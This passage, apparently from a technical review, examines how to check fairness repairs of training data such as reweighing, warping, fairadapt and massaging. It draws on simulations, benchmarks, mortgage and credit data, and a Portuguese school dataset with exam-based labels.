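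A repair that picks the wrong people in a consistent pattern would still pass. If discrimination had changed how people rank within their group, a rank-preserving repair would keep that order, and a model trained on the repaired data could reproduce it and score very well. A repair that lowered White applicants' approval rate to the Black rate could also score close to 1.

The circularity is even plainer when a checker scores the repaired labels without training a model. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi, 2025) does this in the first stage of FairPrep, a benchmark for data repairs. Reweighing completely removed the gap in positive labels between groups on the Adult, COMPAS and German Credit datasets, as its formula ensures. The disparate impact remover changes only features, so it could not change any of the label measures, yet Oldfield and colleagues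 take the unchanged results as a sign that the remover is insufficient alone.

Oldfield and colleagues also tested learned fair representations, a method that re-encodes people's data to hide group membership while keeping information useful for the task. On German Credit it scored perfectly by making all 1,000 labels positive. On COMPAS it cut the number of positive labels from 2,795 to 161, out of 5,278. The gap between the groups' positive rates fell from 13.5 points to 0.8, but the ratio of those rates stayed at 0.79. With so few positive labels, the gap in points could not be large. They warn that such data may be unusable. A checker can catch this failure by reporting the number of positive labels next to the fairness score.

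### Comparing the models before and after

Bothmann and colleagues don't accept the standard group measures as a test of their warping method. They object that demographic parity and similar measures express no clearly defined concept of fairness, and so cannot settle whether a model is unfair or whether the repair behind it worked. For real data, they propose training one model on the raw data and another on the repaired data, then comparing four things:

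- how well each model predicts
- how each person's prediction changes
- which people's features the repair changed most
- which features the repair changed most

The experiment used the German Credit dataset, with gender as the protected attribute and 200 of the 1,000 people as the test set. The causal graph was chosen for illustration, without evidence that it was correct.

Before the repair, accuracy was 71% for both men and women. After warping it was 70% for men and 75% for women, and after fairadapt it was 72% for men and 69% for women. Bothmann and colleagues describe the rise to 75% as better performance for the disadvantaged group, but only about 31% of the people in the data are women, so the rise amounts to two or three more women classified correctly in the test set. Bothmann and colleagues also warn against calling either model better on this basis, since each predicts a different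 set of labels.

Warping raised the predicted chance of being a good credit risk for all the women, and most for young women. For one 22-year-old woman with small savings, it rose from 0.58 to 0.79. The repair had moved her out of the small-savings category and increased her loan amount from 1,567 to 2,095. Men's predictions did not change significantly on average, although two men aged 57 and 66 each lost about 4 percentage points. With fairadapt, the largest gain was 28 points, for a 24-year-old woman.

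The results were similar for the people whose features changed most, so Bothmann and colleagues omit the details. Savings changed most under both repairs, with a normalised change of 0.24 for warping and 0.28 for fairadapt, compared with 0.01 and 0.07 for the loan amount. They infer that gender discrimination in the data is strongest in savings. Age could not change because their graph has no arrow from gender to age.

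These comparisons describe what a repair did but don't show whether it was good, since a bad repair also changes some people and features more than others. Warping and fairadapt agree, but this is only mildly reassuring because both relied on the same graph. The comparisons are most useful for finding specific claims that someone can investigate. For the 22-year-old, the repair implies that a man of her age with the same rank among men would not have had small savings. A loan officer, or better data on young people's savings, might show whether that is plausible.

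Bothmann and colleagues also report how many of five standard group measures each German Credit model satisfied. The raw model satisfied one, a model without the gender column three, fairadapt four and warping all five. These counts don't reliably rank the repairs, because in their simulations, warping with an arrow missing from the graph still satisfied four of the five measures on average while leaving a 3.6-point gap in predicted risk.

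They are right that passing such checks doesn't prove that a repair worked, but their view that failing them disproves nothing is too strong if the target is the strict FiND world. Leininger and colleagues show that in that world, a model that uses only the fair features satisfies demographic parity. If such a model has a clear gap on repaired test data, and the test set is large enough to rule out chance, something is wrong with the repair.

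### Why fair data can give unfair predictions

A model can treat groups differently even if its training labels do not. Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *An exploration of algorithmic discrimination in data and classification*, give an example with two women and two men. One woman performed well and had a good outcome, while the other performed poorly and had a bad one. Both men performed poorly, but one had a good outcome. Half of each group therefore had a good outcome. A model that is not allowed to use gender will predict from performance, so it gives a good outcome to one woman and neither man.

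Zhang, Wu and Wu (2017), in *Achieving Non-Discrimination in Prediction*, derive a simple formula for this. In any group, the share of people with a positive prediction equals the share with a positive label, plus the false positives, minus the false negatives, all as shares of the whole group. Subtracting one group's figure from the other's gives

prediction gap = label gap + error bias,

where the error bias is the difference between the groups in false positives minus false negatives. In the example, the label gap is zero, but half of the men are false negatives, so the prediction gap is 50 points. Only the sum matters, so a model with balanced errors will still pass on a gap in its training labels.

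The two terms can also cancel. In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, one of six women and six of eight men have a positive label, but a model gives positive predictions to half of each group. A model without a gap is therefore poor evidence that its training data was fair.

Reweighing equalises the labels in the Wisconsin data but leaves the gap in debt ratios. If a model trained on this data approved only people with a low debt ratio, it would approve 29.8% of Black applicants and 37.1% of White applicants. This extreme example shows how a gap in the features can become a gap in the predictions even when the labels are equalised.

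To see how large the problem might be, Zhang and colleagues fitted a causal model to the Adult census data and treated the model as the truth. In this model, men were 13 percentage points more likely than women to have a high income. The researchers generated 100 training sets from the model at each of three sizes, and repaired them with either massaging, which changes only labels, or a version of the disparate impact remover. They then trained decision trees on the repaired sets and measured the gap in predictions for the unrepaired population.

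| Training set of 10,000 | Gap in training data | Gap in predictions |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 12.9 points | 13.8 points |
| Massaging | 0.02 points | 6.1 points |
| Massaging, then adjusting the predictions | 0.02 points | 1.3 points |
| Disparate impact remover, then adjusting the predictions | 0.1 points | 10.7 points |

Massaging removed almost all of the gap from the data but only about half of it from the predictions. More data hardly helped, since the prediction gap was 6.8 points with 500 people and 6.1 with 10,000. The adjustment flips some predictions at random within each group until the error bias is small. It reduced the gap to 1.3 points, but a checker who looked only at this final figure would credit the repair with a reduction that came from the random flips.

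The reported data gap of 0.1 points for the disparate impact remover is puzzling. Zhang and colleagues define the gap by the labels, which the remover normally doesn't change, so we would expect it to stay at about 13 points. The remaining prediction gap of 10.7 points is still a useful warning, because it comes from applying the model to people whose features had not been repaired.

### When nobody repairs the new applicants

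Zhang and colleagues prove that if a repair changes only labels, and the sum of the label gap and error bias in the repaired training data is small, the gap in predictions for new people will probably be small too. The guarantee includes a margin for sampling error, and this margin is larger for more flexible models. The guarantee does not cover repairs that change features, because the lender then uses the model on a different kind of applicant than it was trained on.

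They conclude that a repair should modify only the labels. This is sound advice for someone who wants a guarantee of demographic parity and cannot repair new records, but not for someone who wants to recover the FiND world, where the features would also be different.

Bothmann and colleagues instead warp each new person's features before making a prediction. The third row of the table of combinations describes a lender that skips this step, so the parity score of 0.994 in the fourth row does not apply to that lender.

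The appFiND results give a rough idea of how large the effect of the omission might be. Repairing the test data cut the unconstrained model's gap in average scores from about 20 points to about 15. If a lender trained a model on repaired data without race, then scored raw applications, a gap of about 5 points might return. The gap could be larger or smaller because the new model would weigh the features differently. Testing the model on raw records as well would give the actual figure.

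### Benchmarks on ordinary records

In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) compared ten fairness methods, four of them data repairs, on US census tasks. They report results for one task, predicting who has public health insurance, using data on 1.1 million people with sex, age and race as protected attributes. They trained neural networks using each method at many strengths and measured how far any group's average score was from the overall average, as a percentage of that average.

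The repairs rarely reduced the deviation to a low value. With sex, age and race considered separately, the largest deviation was 17% without any intervention. Label flipping, which changes training labels, never reduced it below 16%. Learned fair representations did, but their AUC was 63.0%, compared with 81.2% for an ordinary model. One method that adds a fairness penalty during training also reduced the deviation below 16%, and kept the AUC at 81.2%.

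Yes-or-no decisions were harder for almost every method, not just for data repair. None of the repairs brought the largest deviation down to 30%, and four of the five methods that intervene during training also failed to do so. The best result came from setting a separate cut-off for each group after training, which met the limit with an accuracy of 78.3%, half a point below the ordinary model.

They are also evidence against the repairs only if a fair world would have equal rates. It isn't obvious that public health insurance should be equally common among younger and older people, so a repair that left some of that difference might be correct.

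A parity score at a single cut-off can make a repair look better or worse than it would at the cut-off a lender actually uses. In FairPrep's second stage, Oldfield and colleagues trained logistic regression on the Adult data and tried every cut-off from 0.01 to 0.99. Without a repair, the fairness measures varied considerably with the cut-off. After reweighing, most of them stayed closer to parity across the range, and balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on positives and on negatives, was about the same.

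*Where to Intervene?* (Angelozzi and Arcolezi, 2026), the most recent of these benchmarks, tests models on real held-out records. Its main experiments train them on synthetic data with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit the influence of any one person's record. Of the three repairs it covers, reweighing gave the steadiest improvement. It reduced the demographic parity gap but lowered accuracy somewhat and did little to equalise true positive rates. Results with the disparate impact remover were mostly indistinguishable from those with no intervention. Models trained on learned fair representations had gaps close to zero but predicted much worse, and on COMPAS this repair sometimes left only one class of label, so training failed.

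Angelozzi and Arcolezi also combined predictive performance and the group gap into one score with equal weights. On that score, adjusting predictions after training beat the repairs in 72.8% of matched comparisons. The repairs may have been at a disadvantage because they had to work on the noisy synthetic data itself, so the margin could differ with ordinary training data.

The combined score also rises when predictions agree with the recorded labels. If those labels are biased, a repair that correctly moves predictions away from them lowers the score. Defrance and colleagues had less biased labels for one small school dataset, and the methods that did best on the usual labels did worse on these.

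## Simulations in which the fair data is known

Researchers who generate their own data can make the comparison that is impossible in Wisconsin. The usual design has four steps:

1. Generate a fair dataset.
2. Copy it and inject a known bias into the copy, for example by changing some of one group's labels or deleting some of its rows.
3. Repair the copy without looking at the original.
4. Compare the repaired copy, or a model trained on it, with the original.

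An invented example shows what the last step adds. Of 1,000 potential Black applicants, a fair lender would approve 679 and reject 321, which matches the White approval rate of 67.9% in Wisconsin. In one copy of the data, all 1,000 apply, and prejudiced lenders wrongly reject 193 of the 679. In another copy, every decision is correct, but only 303 of the 679 apply, along with all 321 of the others. The approval rate is 48.6% in both copies.

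Reweighing gives approved applicants the same extra weight in both copies, which brings each to an approval rate of 66.8%. In the copy with missing applicants, this almost restores the fair data, because every label is right and the extra weight makes up for the people who never applied. In the copy with prejudiced lenders, 193 of the 514 rejections (38%) are still wrong. Comparing the labels with the originals reveals this difference, which the approval rates don't show.

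### Label bias and selection bias

Much of this work goes back to *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), in which Wick, Panda and Tristan questioned the belief that fairness always reduces accuracy. They generated some datasets with fair labels that were independent of the protected attribute. For others, they treated the recorded labels in the COMPAS reoffending data as fair and added label bias. Because reoffending rates in COMPAS differ between groups, they also prepared test data in which the rates were equal.

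They compared six models. One was an ordinary classifier trained on the biased labels, and another was the same classifier trained on the fair labels, to show the best result one could hope for. A third guessed at random. The other three were designed to be fair: logistic regression after reweighing, a classifier with a fairness penalty calculated on its training data, and a classifier with the same penalty calculated on extra, unlabelled data. They measured accuracy with F1, which combines precision with the share of actual positives that a model finds, and repeated everything ten times.

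The fairer models sometimes did worse than the ordinary one on biased test labels, as earlier studies had found. But they did better on the fair labels, by a margin that grew as Wick and colleagues injected more label bias. This contrast is the basis of appFiND, which replaces the fair test data with repaired data.

This result depends heavily on the assumption of equal base rates, which favours models that equalise predictions. Wick and colleagues rightly point out that greater fairness doesn't automatically bring greater accuracy, since a model that predicts by coin toss is also fair. But when they tested on the COMPAS data, where base rates are unequal, the fair models were less accurate than the ordinary one at low levels of label bias and more accurate only when the bias was strong.

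Enforcing parity can be more accurate than copying the recorded gap even where two groups really differ, but only if the label bias is large enough. If the true gap is 10 points and label bias widens it to 15, a model that copies the recorded gap is off by 5 points and a model that enforces parity is off by 10. If label bias widens the gap to 30 points, copying is off by 20 points and parity is still off by 10.

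In their other experiment, Wick and colleagues fixed label bias at 20% and added selection bias by making positive cases from the protected group rarer in the training data. The ordinary model became unfair to the protected group. Reweighing and the penalty on the training data overcorrected and became unfair to everyone else. All three lost accuracy on both the biased and the fair labels as the selection bias grew.

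The invented applicants show how a constraint can overshoot. In the copy with missing applicants, a fair lender would approve only 48.6% of the Black applicants in the file. A model that must approve 67.9% of them has to lower its approval threshold. The full group of people who might have applied is better qualified on average, so more than 67.9% of them meet the lower threshold. Favier and colleagues later proved that even the correct model generally fails a parity test on data with this kind of selection bias.

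Only the model with the penalty on unlabelled data stayed close to parity and kept its accuracy. It succeeded because the unlabelled data had no selection bias. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Unlocking Fairness* (2019) calls this requirement a critical limitation, because it isn't obvious how anyone would collect such data. A Wisconsin lender would need the features of everyone who considered a loan, including people whom loan officers talked out of applying.

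### The puzzle of reweighing

Favier and colleagues ran similar experiments with more of the standard repairs. They drew each person's group and label independently, so base rates were equal, and then drew the features one by one from distributions that depended on group and label. They added increasing amounts of label or selection bias, trained on the biased data and tested on the fair data, again averaging over ten repetitions.

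The simulations used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, both on unrepaired data and on data repaired with reweighing or the disparate impact remover. They also included learned fair representations and adversarial debiasing. Adversarial debiasing changes how the model is trained instead of repairing the data. One model is trained to predict the outcome while a second is trained to infer people's group from the first model's predictions.

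| Method | Under label bias | Under selection bias |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial debiasing | Removed most of the disparity and performed best overall | Treated one group disproportionately badly |
| Learned fair representations | Poor performance | Poor performance |
| Disparate impact remover | Fairly stable as bias increased | Fairly stable as bias increased |
| Reweighing | Weak, as expected | Weaker than expected |

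Favier and colleagues suspect that the disparate impact remover did well because of how they generated the data. The remover repairs each feature separately, and the simulated features were unrelated to each other among people with the same group and label. Real loan amounts and debt ratios are probably related even among approved applicants of the same race, so the remover may do worse on mortgage data.

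Reweighing performed poorly on selection bias, even though its weights should reverse that bias almost exactly, as they did for the invented applicants. Favier and colleagues say they have no theoretically sound explanation, but guess that random forests respond less to weights than other models do.

The guess is plausible because a random forest often grows each tree until every end point contains only one kind of label, and at such a point the weights no longer affect the prediction. Repeating the experiment with logistic regression would test this. However, Wick and colleagues combined reweighing with logistic regression, and it still overshot under selection bias. The 20% label bias in the same data may explain the overshoot, since correct weights require correct labels.

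Favier and colleagues also describe those earlier results inconsistently. They first list reweighing among the methods that overshoot under selection bias, but later in the same discussion they write that it handles selection bias and fails on label bias, as their theory predicts. So far, the simulations don't show when reweighing works, even though it is the simplest repair and the theory behind it is clear.

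### A simulation of warping and fairadapt

These experiments evaluate a repair by the model trained on the repaired data. Bothmann and colleagues also compared the repaired data directly with the fair data. They simulated credit applicants, 31% of them women, using a graph in which gender affects loan amount, savings and credit risk but not age. In the fair version, each woman kept her age but had the loan amount, savings and credit risk that corresponded to hers among men.

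The simulation had 1,000 runs, each with 10,000 people for training and 1,000 for testing. Each run repaired the biased data with warping and with fairadapt, then trained logistic regressions on the biased, repaired and fair data. A repeat of the study introduced an error in the graph. Gender now also affected age, but the repairs still used the old graph, so neither adjusted age.

| | Warping, correct graph | Fairadapt, correct graph | Warping, arrow missing | Fairadapt, arrow missing |
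|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap in predicted risk before repair | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.172 | 0.172 |
| Average gap after repair | −0.002 | 0.001 | 0.036 | 0.056 |
| Runs where loan amounts differed detectably from the fair data | 0% | 8.8% | 17% | 12% |
| Runs where savings differed detectably | 0.4% | 27.6% | 4% | 93% |
| Runs where credit risk differed detectably | 0% | 17.9% | 0% | 90% |
| Rank correlation with the fair world | 0.893 | 0.811 | 0.952 | 0.822 |

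With the correct graph, both repairs almost eliminated the average gap, and fairadapt did slightly better on this measure. But its result varied about twice as much from run to run, its repaired columns differed from the fair ones much more often, and it was less accurate about individuals.

The comparison gave warping an advantage, however. Bothmann and colleagues used it with regression models of the same type that had generated the data, so it only had to estimate their coefficients. Fairadapt used its default quantile regression forests, which had to learn the shape of each distribution from the data alone. On real data, nobody knows the right type of model, and the more flexible method might perform as well or better.

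The tests for detectable differences are also lenient. A test at the 5% level should raise a false alarm in about 5% of runs even after a perfect repair, but warping almost never triggered one. A likely reason is that Bothmann and colleagues used the same random seed for the biased and the fair data, which makes the two samples more alike than the tests assume. Each test set contained only about 310 women, so the tests could also easily miss small errors.

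The fair world in this study also suits both repairs, because each woman keeps the same rank among women in the fair data. The study therefore doesn't test what happens if discrimination changes people's order within their group, which is the main worry about rank-preserving repairs.

### Which checks would have caught the missing arrow

When the arrow was missing from the graph, warping removed about four fifths of the gap and fairadapt about two thirds. Someone with the fair data would see the remaining error by comparing predictions, but not from the rank correlation, which was higher for both methods than with the correct graph. Bothmann and colleagues attribute this rise to the stronger discrimination in these runs.

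Without the fair data, a checker could have caught the error most easily by comparing the ages of men and women. The graph implies that gender and age are unrelated, but they were related in the data. Training a classifier to predict gender from all the repaired columns could also have revealed the problem, provided age was one of the inputs.

Comparing models' average scores on the repaired test data would also have worked. After warping with the wrong graph, the gap was between 2.0 and 5.1 points in 95% of runs, clearly above zero. After fairadapt with the wrong graph, the range was 2.4 to 8.8 points. The low end of that range overlaps with the gaps that fairadapt sometimes produced with the correct graph, so a checker could have mistaken a few of these failures for chance.

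Comparing the repaired outcomes would have been much less sensitive than comparing predicted scores. In a test set of 310 women and 690 men, chance typically produces a difference of about 3 percentage points between the shares of women and men who are good credit risks. Predicted scores vary less from person to person than yes-or-no outcomes do, so the same test set gives a more precise estimate of the gap in average scores.

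The standard group measures gave mixed results. Bothmann and colleagues report each one as the women's rate divided by the men's, and accept values between 0.95 and about 1.05.

| Women's rate divided by men's | Warping, correct graph | Warping, arrow missing | Fairadapt, correct graph | Fairadapt, arrow missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive predictions | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.943 |
| False positives | 0.976 | 0.710 | 1.089 | 1.089 |

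The error in warping did not show up in demographic parity for yes-or-no predictions, even though the average scores differed, but it showed clearly in the false positive rate. For fairadapt, demographic parity fell just outside the accepted range. The false positive ratio was the same with the right graph as with the wrong one, so it could not be used to tell which graph was right.

A bad false positive ratio doesn't prove that the graph is wrong either. When Bothmann and colleagues used the correct graph but warped men to the women's distribution, the ratio was 1.436, although the gap in average scores was under one point. A bad ratio is a reason to check further, starting with whether the groups differ in the columns that the repair left unchanged.

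This error was relatively easy to find because the missing arrow led from the protected attribute to a recorded variable. A hidden common cause of savings and credit risk could be harder to find, because it might not create such a difference between men and women.

### Tools that inject a chosen bias

Several groups have built reusable software for such simulations. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool with six stages. The user chooses a dataset, the biases to inject, a type of model, a fairness method and the measures, and the tool plots the results. It treats the starting data as fair and adds bias only to the training data, so the test data stays fair.

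In one demonstration, Akpinar and colleagues deleted a growing share of one group's rows, then used a repair that removes the correlation between the protected attribute and the other features. In tests on biased data, the repair seemed to improve the model as the bias increased, but performance on the fair data did not improve significantly. They warn that testing only on biased data can give "a false sense of progress".

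Their main case study shows how much data a correction can need even when its assumptions hold. Avrim Blum and Kevin Stangl had proved in 2020 that a model can recover from a dataset that lacks some of the minority's positive cases by using equalised odds, a fairness constraint that requires equal true positive and false positive rates across groups. The proof assumes equal base rates and unlimited data.

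Akpinar and colleagues tried it with finite data, a minority of 20% and a simple model with seven parameters. On average, the constrained model's predictions for new people matched those of the best possible model 84% of the time with 300 training rows, 94% with 3,000 and 98% with 30,000. With 3,000 rows, the constrained model did worse than an unconstrained one when the bias had deleted 20% or less of the minority's positive cases.

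The method also failed when its assumptions did not hold. When the base rates were 50% in the minority and 80% in the majority, it agreed with the best model on only 42% of minority cases. Its performance for the minority also got worse as the two groups' rates of label errors moved further apart, in either direction.

This method is a constraint and not a data repair, but a repair also has to estimate what happened to a small group. The Wisconsin training data contains about 3,500 Black applicants. The sandbox's minority had about 600 people in the medium-sized experiment and 6,000 in the largest, before any deletions. Wisconsin lies between the two, so it isn't safe to assume that the file is large enough. (The simulation also flipped 40% of all labels at random, which is probably far more noise than in mortgage decisions and would increase the amount of data needed.)

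Another generator comes from Baumann, Castelnovo and colleagues (2023), in *Bias on Demand*. Researchers have since used it in quite different ways. In *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025), Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues adapted it to inject three kinds of bias:

- label bias
- measurement bias, where the recorded features are wrong but the outcome depends on the true ones
- historical bias, where discrimination has changed people's features and the outcomes have changed with them

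The FiND view of the Wisconsin debt ratios is an example of historical bias.

Adriaensen and colleagues trained models on the biased data and tested them on unbiased data. Massaging, the repair that changes only labels, and the other existing corrections were generally good at equalising predictions but had limited accuracy on the unbiased data. When the groups' true rates differed, these methods wrongly forced the gap in predictions to zero.

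Their own method requires the user to describe how the bias works and how common it is, then trains a model to predict the labels as they were before the bias. With the correct description, it came close to a model trained on unbiased data and kept the legitimate difference between the groups. They also tested wrong estimates of the amount of bias. When the true bias probability was 0.3, assuming 0.3 gave the best results, but small errors did little harm. The method may therefore help anyone with a rough estimate of the bias, but nobody has one for Wisconsin, and Adriaensen and colleagues point out that trying to learn the amount of bias together with the model leaves no unique best answer.

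Angelozzi and Arcolezi used Bias on Demand to generate one of the datasets in their 2026 benchmark, with 30,000 records in each of six configurations. They adjusted the settings until the unfairness measures were high. But they scored the models on held-out records from the same generated data. This shows whether a repair reduces the gap between groups, which real records could also show. Their test doesn't use the main advantage of a simulation, which is that the labels from before the bias are available.

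Newer tools simulate the process behind the data in more detail. *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (Inácio, Kokkinogenis and colleagues, 2025) models a loan application process in which two groups face several systemic biases. It applies corrections to the resulting data or during training, and examines how each one changes the way a classifier uses the features. This could help to show whether a repair fails and why.

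### Choosing a bias for the dataset in question

A successful simulation shows that a repair can work if the bias is of the assumed kind, but not that the real data has that kind of bias. Akpinar and colleagues make the same point about their sandbox and warn against treating its results as proof that a method works in practice. The results for the invented applicants depended heavily on the kind of bias assumed, since reweighing nearly restored the fair data under one explanation of the Wisconsin gap but left 38% of the rejections wrong under the other.

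A repair's failure in a simulation is more informative than its success, especially if the simulated world suits the repair. In a simulated world with equal base rates, learned fair representations did poorly under both of the biases that Favier and colleagues tried, so there is little reason to expect them to do better on messier data. Warping's good results are weaker evidence because the simulated world met the method's assumptions.

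A simulation for Wisconsin could at least use realistic features. A checker could take only the roughly 79,450 White applicants and randomly assign 5.2% of them, about 4,130 people, to an invented group. Membership in this group had no effect on the recorded approvals, so they can serve as the fair labels. The checker would then change 28% of the invented group's approvals to rejections, run each repair, and count how many of the roughly 785 changed labels it restores. This count would make it easy to spot a repair that approves the right number of people but mostly the wrong ones.

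The checker should then repeat this with other biases, including some that break the repair's assumptions. Favier and colleagues let the bias depend only on a person's group and true label, which they acknowledge is a simplification. But lenders who avoid one neighbourhood would concentrate their wrong rejections there, and a rank-preserving repair might reverse few of them. The checker could also test the repair against historical bias by raising the invented group's debt ratios before applying it.

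If a repair does well under every bias that people familiar with Wisconsin lending consider plausible, knowing which bias is present matters less. If it does well under only some, the checker needs outside evidence about which is present, such as interviews with people who decided not to apply or a second review of rejected applications.

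## Real datasets with a second, less biased set of labels

A few real datasets have two sets of labels for the same people, one biased and the other closer to the truth. A researcher can repair the biased labels, train a model on them and test it against the other set, without simulating either the people or the bias. Such datasets are rare because a biased decision usually prevents anyone from observing the truth. For example, a lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

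### Asking people to guess exam results

In *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML* (2022), Lenders and Calders avoided this problem by choosing an outcome that everyone had a chance to achieve. They used public records of pupils at two Portuguese secondary schools who had all taken an exam in maths or Portuguese. The exam result became the less biased label. For the biased label, they asked volunteers to guess the results from short descriptions of the pupils. *Real-life performance of fairness interventions* (Lenders and Calders, 2023) presents the full dataset, and *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination* (Lenders, 2024) gives more detail.

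The dataset has 856 records, half of them about boys. Each of the 107 volunteers judged four boys and four girls, so each record has only one judgement. The volunteers saw a first name, which revealed the pupil's sex, and eight facts such as study time, absences and alcohol consumption. They ranked the eight pupils and predicted a grade for each from 0 to 20, where 10 is a pass.

Lenders and Calders expected the volunteers to stereotype boys as lazy and immature, and they reinforced this stereotype for about 70% of the volunteers. Some of these volunteers first saw three example pupils, two boys with grades of 5 and 10 and a girl with 17. Others saw a graph suggesting that certain risk factors harm boys more than girls. For example, having more than six absences supposedly made boys about 15% more likely to fail and girls about 4% more likely.

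A pilot study with 157 people provides the clearest evidence of prejudice. Everyone judged the same eight pupils, but for each pupil, about half the participants saw a name of the opposite sex. For some pupils, participants predicted lower grades when the name was a boy's, although everything else was identical. The main study did not swap names, so its errors could also come from prejudice about things that boys do more often than girls.

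Lenders and Calders turned the guesses into labels for their tests by marking the top two pupils in each set of eight as passing and the bottom two as failing.

| | Boys | Girls |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the exam | 346 of 428 (80.8%) | 361 of 428 (84.3%) |
| Marked as passing in the biased labels | 248 (57.9%) | 324 (75.7%) |
| Passed, but marked as failing | 105 | 54 |
| Failed, but marked as passing | 7 | 17 |

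The gap grew from its true value of 3.5 percentage points to 17.8 points, close to the 19-point gap in the Wisconsin mortgage data. In this dataset, unlike the mortgage data, the exam results show which labels are wrong.

The errors depended on more than sex. Among pupils who studied for less than two hours, the biased labels wrongly marked 36% of the boys and 32% of the girls as failing. Among the heaviest drinkers, the figures were 34% of the boys and 37% of the girls. Boys far outnumbered girls in both categories, so prejudice about drinking and idleness hurt boys more. Favier and colleagues assumed in their simulations that label bias depends only on a person's group and true label, which is too simple for this data.

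Some of the errors came from the labelling rule rather than from prejudice. The rule labelled at least two pupils in every eight as failing, or 214 in total, although only 149 had failed the exam. Even a perfect ranking would therefore have wrongly labelled at least 65 pupils as failing.

### Which methods did best on each set of labels

Lenders and Calders tested two repairs and two methods that change the training:

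- Massaging marks some boys up and the same number of girls down until the pass rates are equal. It picks the pupils with the help of a model's ranking.
- Situation testing compares a pupil with the most similar boys and the most similar girls. If the similar girls passed much more often, it treats the pupil's label as discriminatory.
- Exponentiated gradient reduction retrains an ordinary model repeatedly, changing how much each error counts, until the groups' rates of positive predictions are about equal.
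- Meta-fair learning builds a model that is as accurate as possible under a fairness constraint.

They combined the first three with logistic regression, a random forest and a neural network, and plotted the average results of ten-fold cross-validation.

On the biased labels, massaging and exponentiated gradient seemed to balance accuracy and fairness well. On the exam results, both reduced the gap between boys and girls but also reduced accuracy. Lenders calls this "window dressing", because more boys received a positive prediction but not necessarily the boys who had passed. This is not quite consistent with the account's description of the model without any intervention as the worst on both measures. Situation testing was more promising, especially with logistic regression. Meta-fair learning had acceptable accuracy but left a fairly large gap.

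Lenders does not analyse the causes, but the counts in the table suggest one for massaging. To equalise the pass rates across the whole dataset, massaging would change 38 boys' labels from fail to pass and 38 girls' labels from pass to fail. Only 17 of the girls labelled as passing had actually failed, so at least 21 of the 38 changes to girls' labels would be wrong. Massaging would also leave the total number of passes at 572, although 707 pupils had actually passed. Reweighing also keeps the overall pass rate unchanged in the weighted data, so neither method can correct labels that are too harsh on both groups.

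The high true pass rate also makes accuracy a poor measure here. A model that predicted a pass for everyone would be right for 82.6% of the pupils and have no gap between the sexes. The published graph's accuracy axis is marked only up to 80%, so most of the trained models probably did no better than that model. A method can therefore gain accuracy on the exam results by predicting more passes. Balanced accuracy would be more informative.

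Defrance and colleagues later used the same dataset in ABCFair, their comparison of ten fairness methods. They treated sex and parents' education as protected attributes, trained a small neural network on the biased labels, and varied the strength of each method. They averaged the results over five random splits of the data.

When tested on the biased labels, fairer models were less accurate. On the exam results, fairer models were more accurate, as in the simulations by Wick and colleagues. The methods with the better trade-off between fairness and accuracy on the biased labels also did worse on the exam results.

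Some reversal is almost inevitable because the two sets of labels in the table disagree about 183 pupils, or 21% of the total. Any prediction for these pupils that is correct on one set is wrong on the other, while predictions for the remaining 673 count the same on both. If two methods do equally well on those 673, whichever is more accurate on the biased labels must be less accurate on the exam results. This is a strong reason not to choose a repair by its accuracy on biased labels. But the reversal alone does not show that the method with the higher accuracy on the exam results identified the right pupils, because it may just have predicted the favourable outcome for more pupils.

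A model that becomes fairer does not always become more accurate on better labels. In the tests by Lenders and Calders, massaging and exponentiated gradient improved fairness but lowered accuracy on the exam results. The study in which both rose used a different set of methods and different models, so it isn't clear why the two studies disagree.

### Telling the model how the labels went wrong

Adriaensen and colleagues used the school data to test ProbLog4Fairness, which models the bias explicitly. For label bias, the user specifies up to four probabilities: for each sex, the chance that a pupil who passed is labelled as failing and the chance that a pupil who failed is labelled as passing.

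In training, the method works roughly as follows:

1. A neural network estimates the probability that a pupil really passed.
2. The program uses the bias probabilities to convert this into the probability of a passing label in the biased data.
3. The method compares that figure with the recorded label and adjusts the network.
4. After training, the user discards the bias model and keeps the network's own estimate.

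For example, suppose the network gives a boy and a girl each a 90% chance of having passed. With the error rates in the table, the boy has a 64% chance of a passing label and the girl has a 79% chance. A failing label is therefore weaker evidence against the boy, so the network adjusts less in response.

Adriaensen and colleagues compared ProbLog4Fairness with massaging, a model without the sex column, and a method that adjusts predictions after training until the groups have equal positive rates. They ran five-fold cross-validation with ten random seeds. On the exam results, ProbLog4Fairness had a higher F1 score than the alternatives, and its gap between boys and girls was close to the true one. On the biased labels, the alternatives appeared to do better, so someone with only those labels would probably have rejected ProbLog4Fairness.

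However, ProbLog4Fairness used information that the other methods did not, because Adriaensen and colleagues estimated its bias probabilities from the exam results. The comparison therefore shows what a method can do when somebody already knows how often the labels are wrong. Lenient predictions also still have an advantage under F1. If a pass counts as the positive outcome, predicting that everyone passed gives an F1 score of 0.90.

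ProbLog4Fairness did not match a model trained on the exam results as closely as it had in simulations, probably because the real labels contained other biases. Two simpler versions had better F1 scores than the full one. One assumed that no failing pupil received a passing label, and the other assumed that the girls' labels were all correct. Both assumptions are false, but the full version relied on some probabilities that were poorly estimated because only 82 boys and 67 girls had failed the exam.

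They also calculate how many people need a second label. To estimate one of the probabilities to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, they need 184 people from the disadvantaged group who deserved a positive label. This number is a cautious bound that holds whatever the true probability is. Halving the margin of error would require about four times as many people.

A second experiment used celebrity photographs for which other researchers had corrected the labels for whether the person's mouth was slightly open. Training on the corrected labels instead of the original ones improved the F1 score on the corrected labels by 10%. ProbLog4Fairness achieved part of this gain using the original labels and a model of how their errors related to smiling, blurriness and high cheekbones. Modelling all three worked much better than modelling any one of them. This shows that the approach can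 work on images, but the errors in these labels were not caused by discrimination.

### When cost stands in for illness

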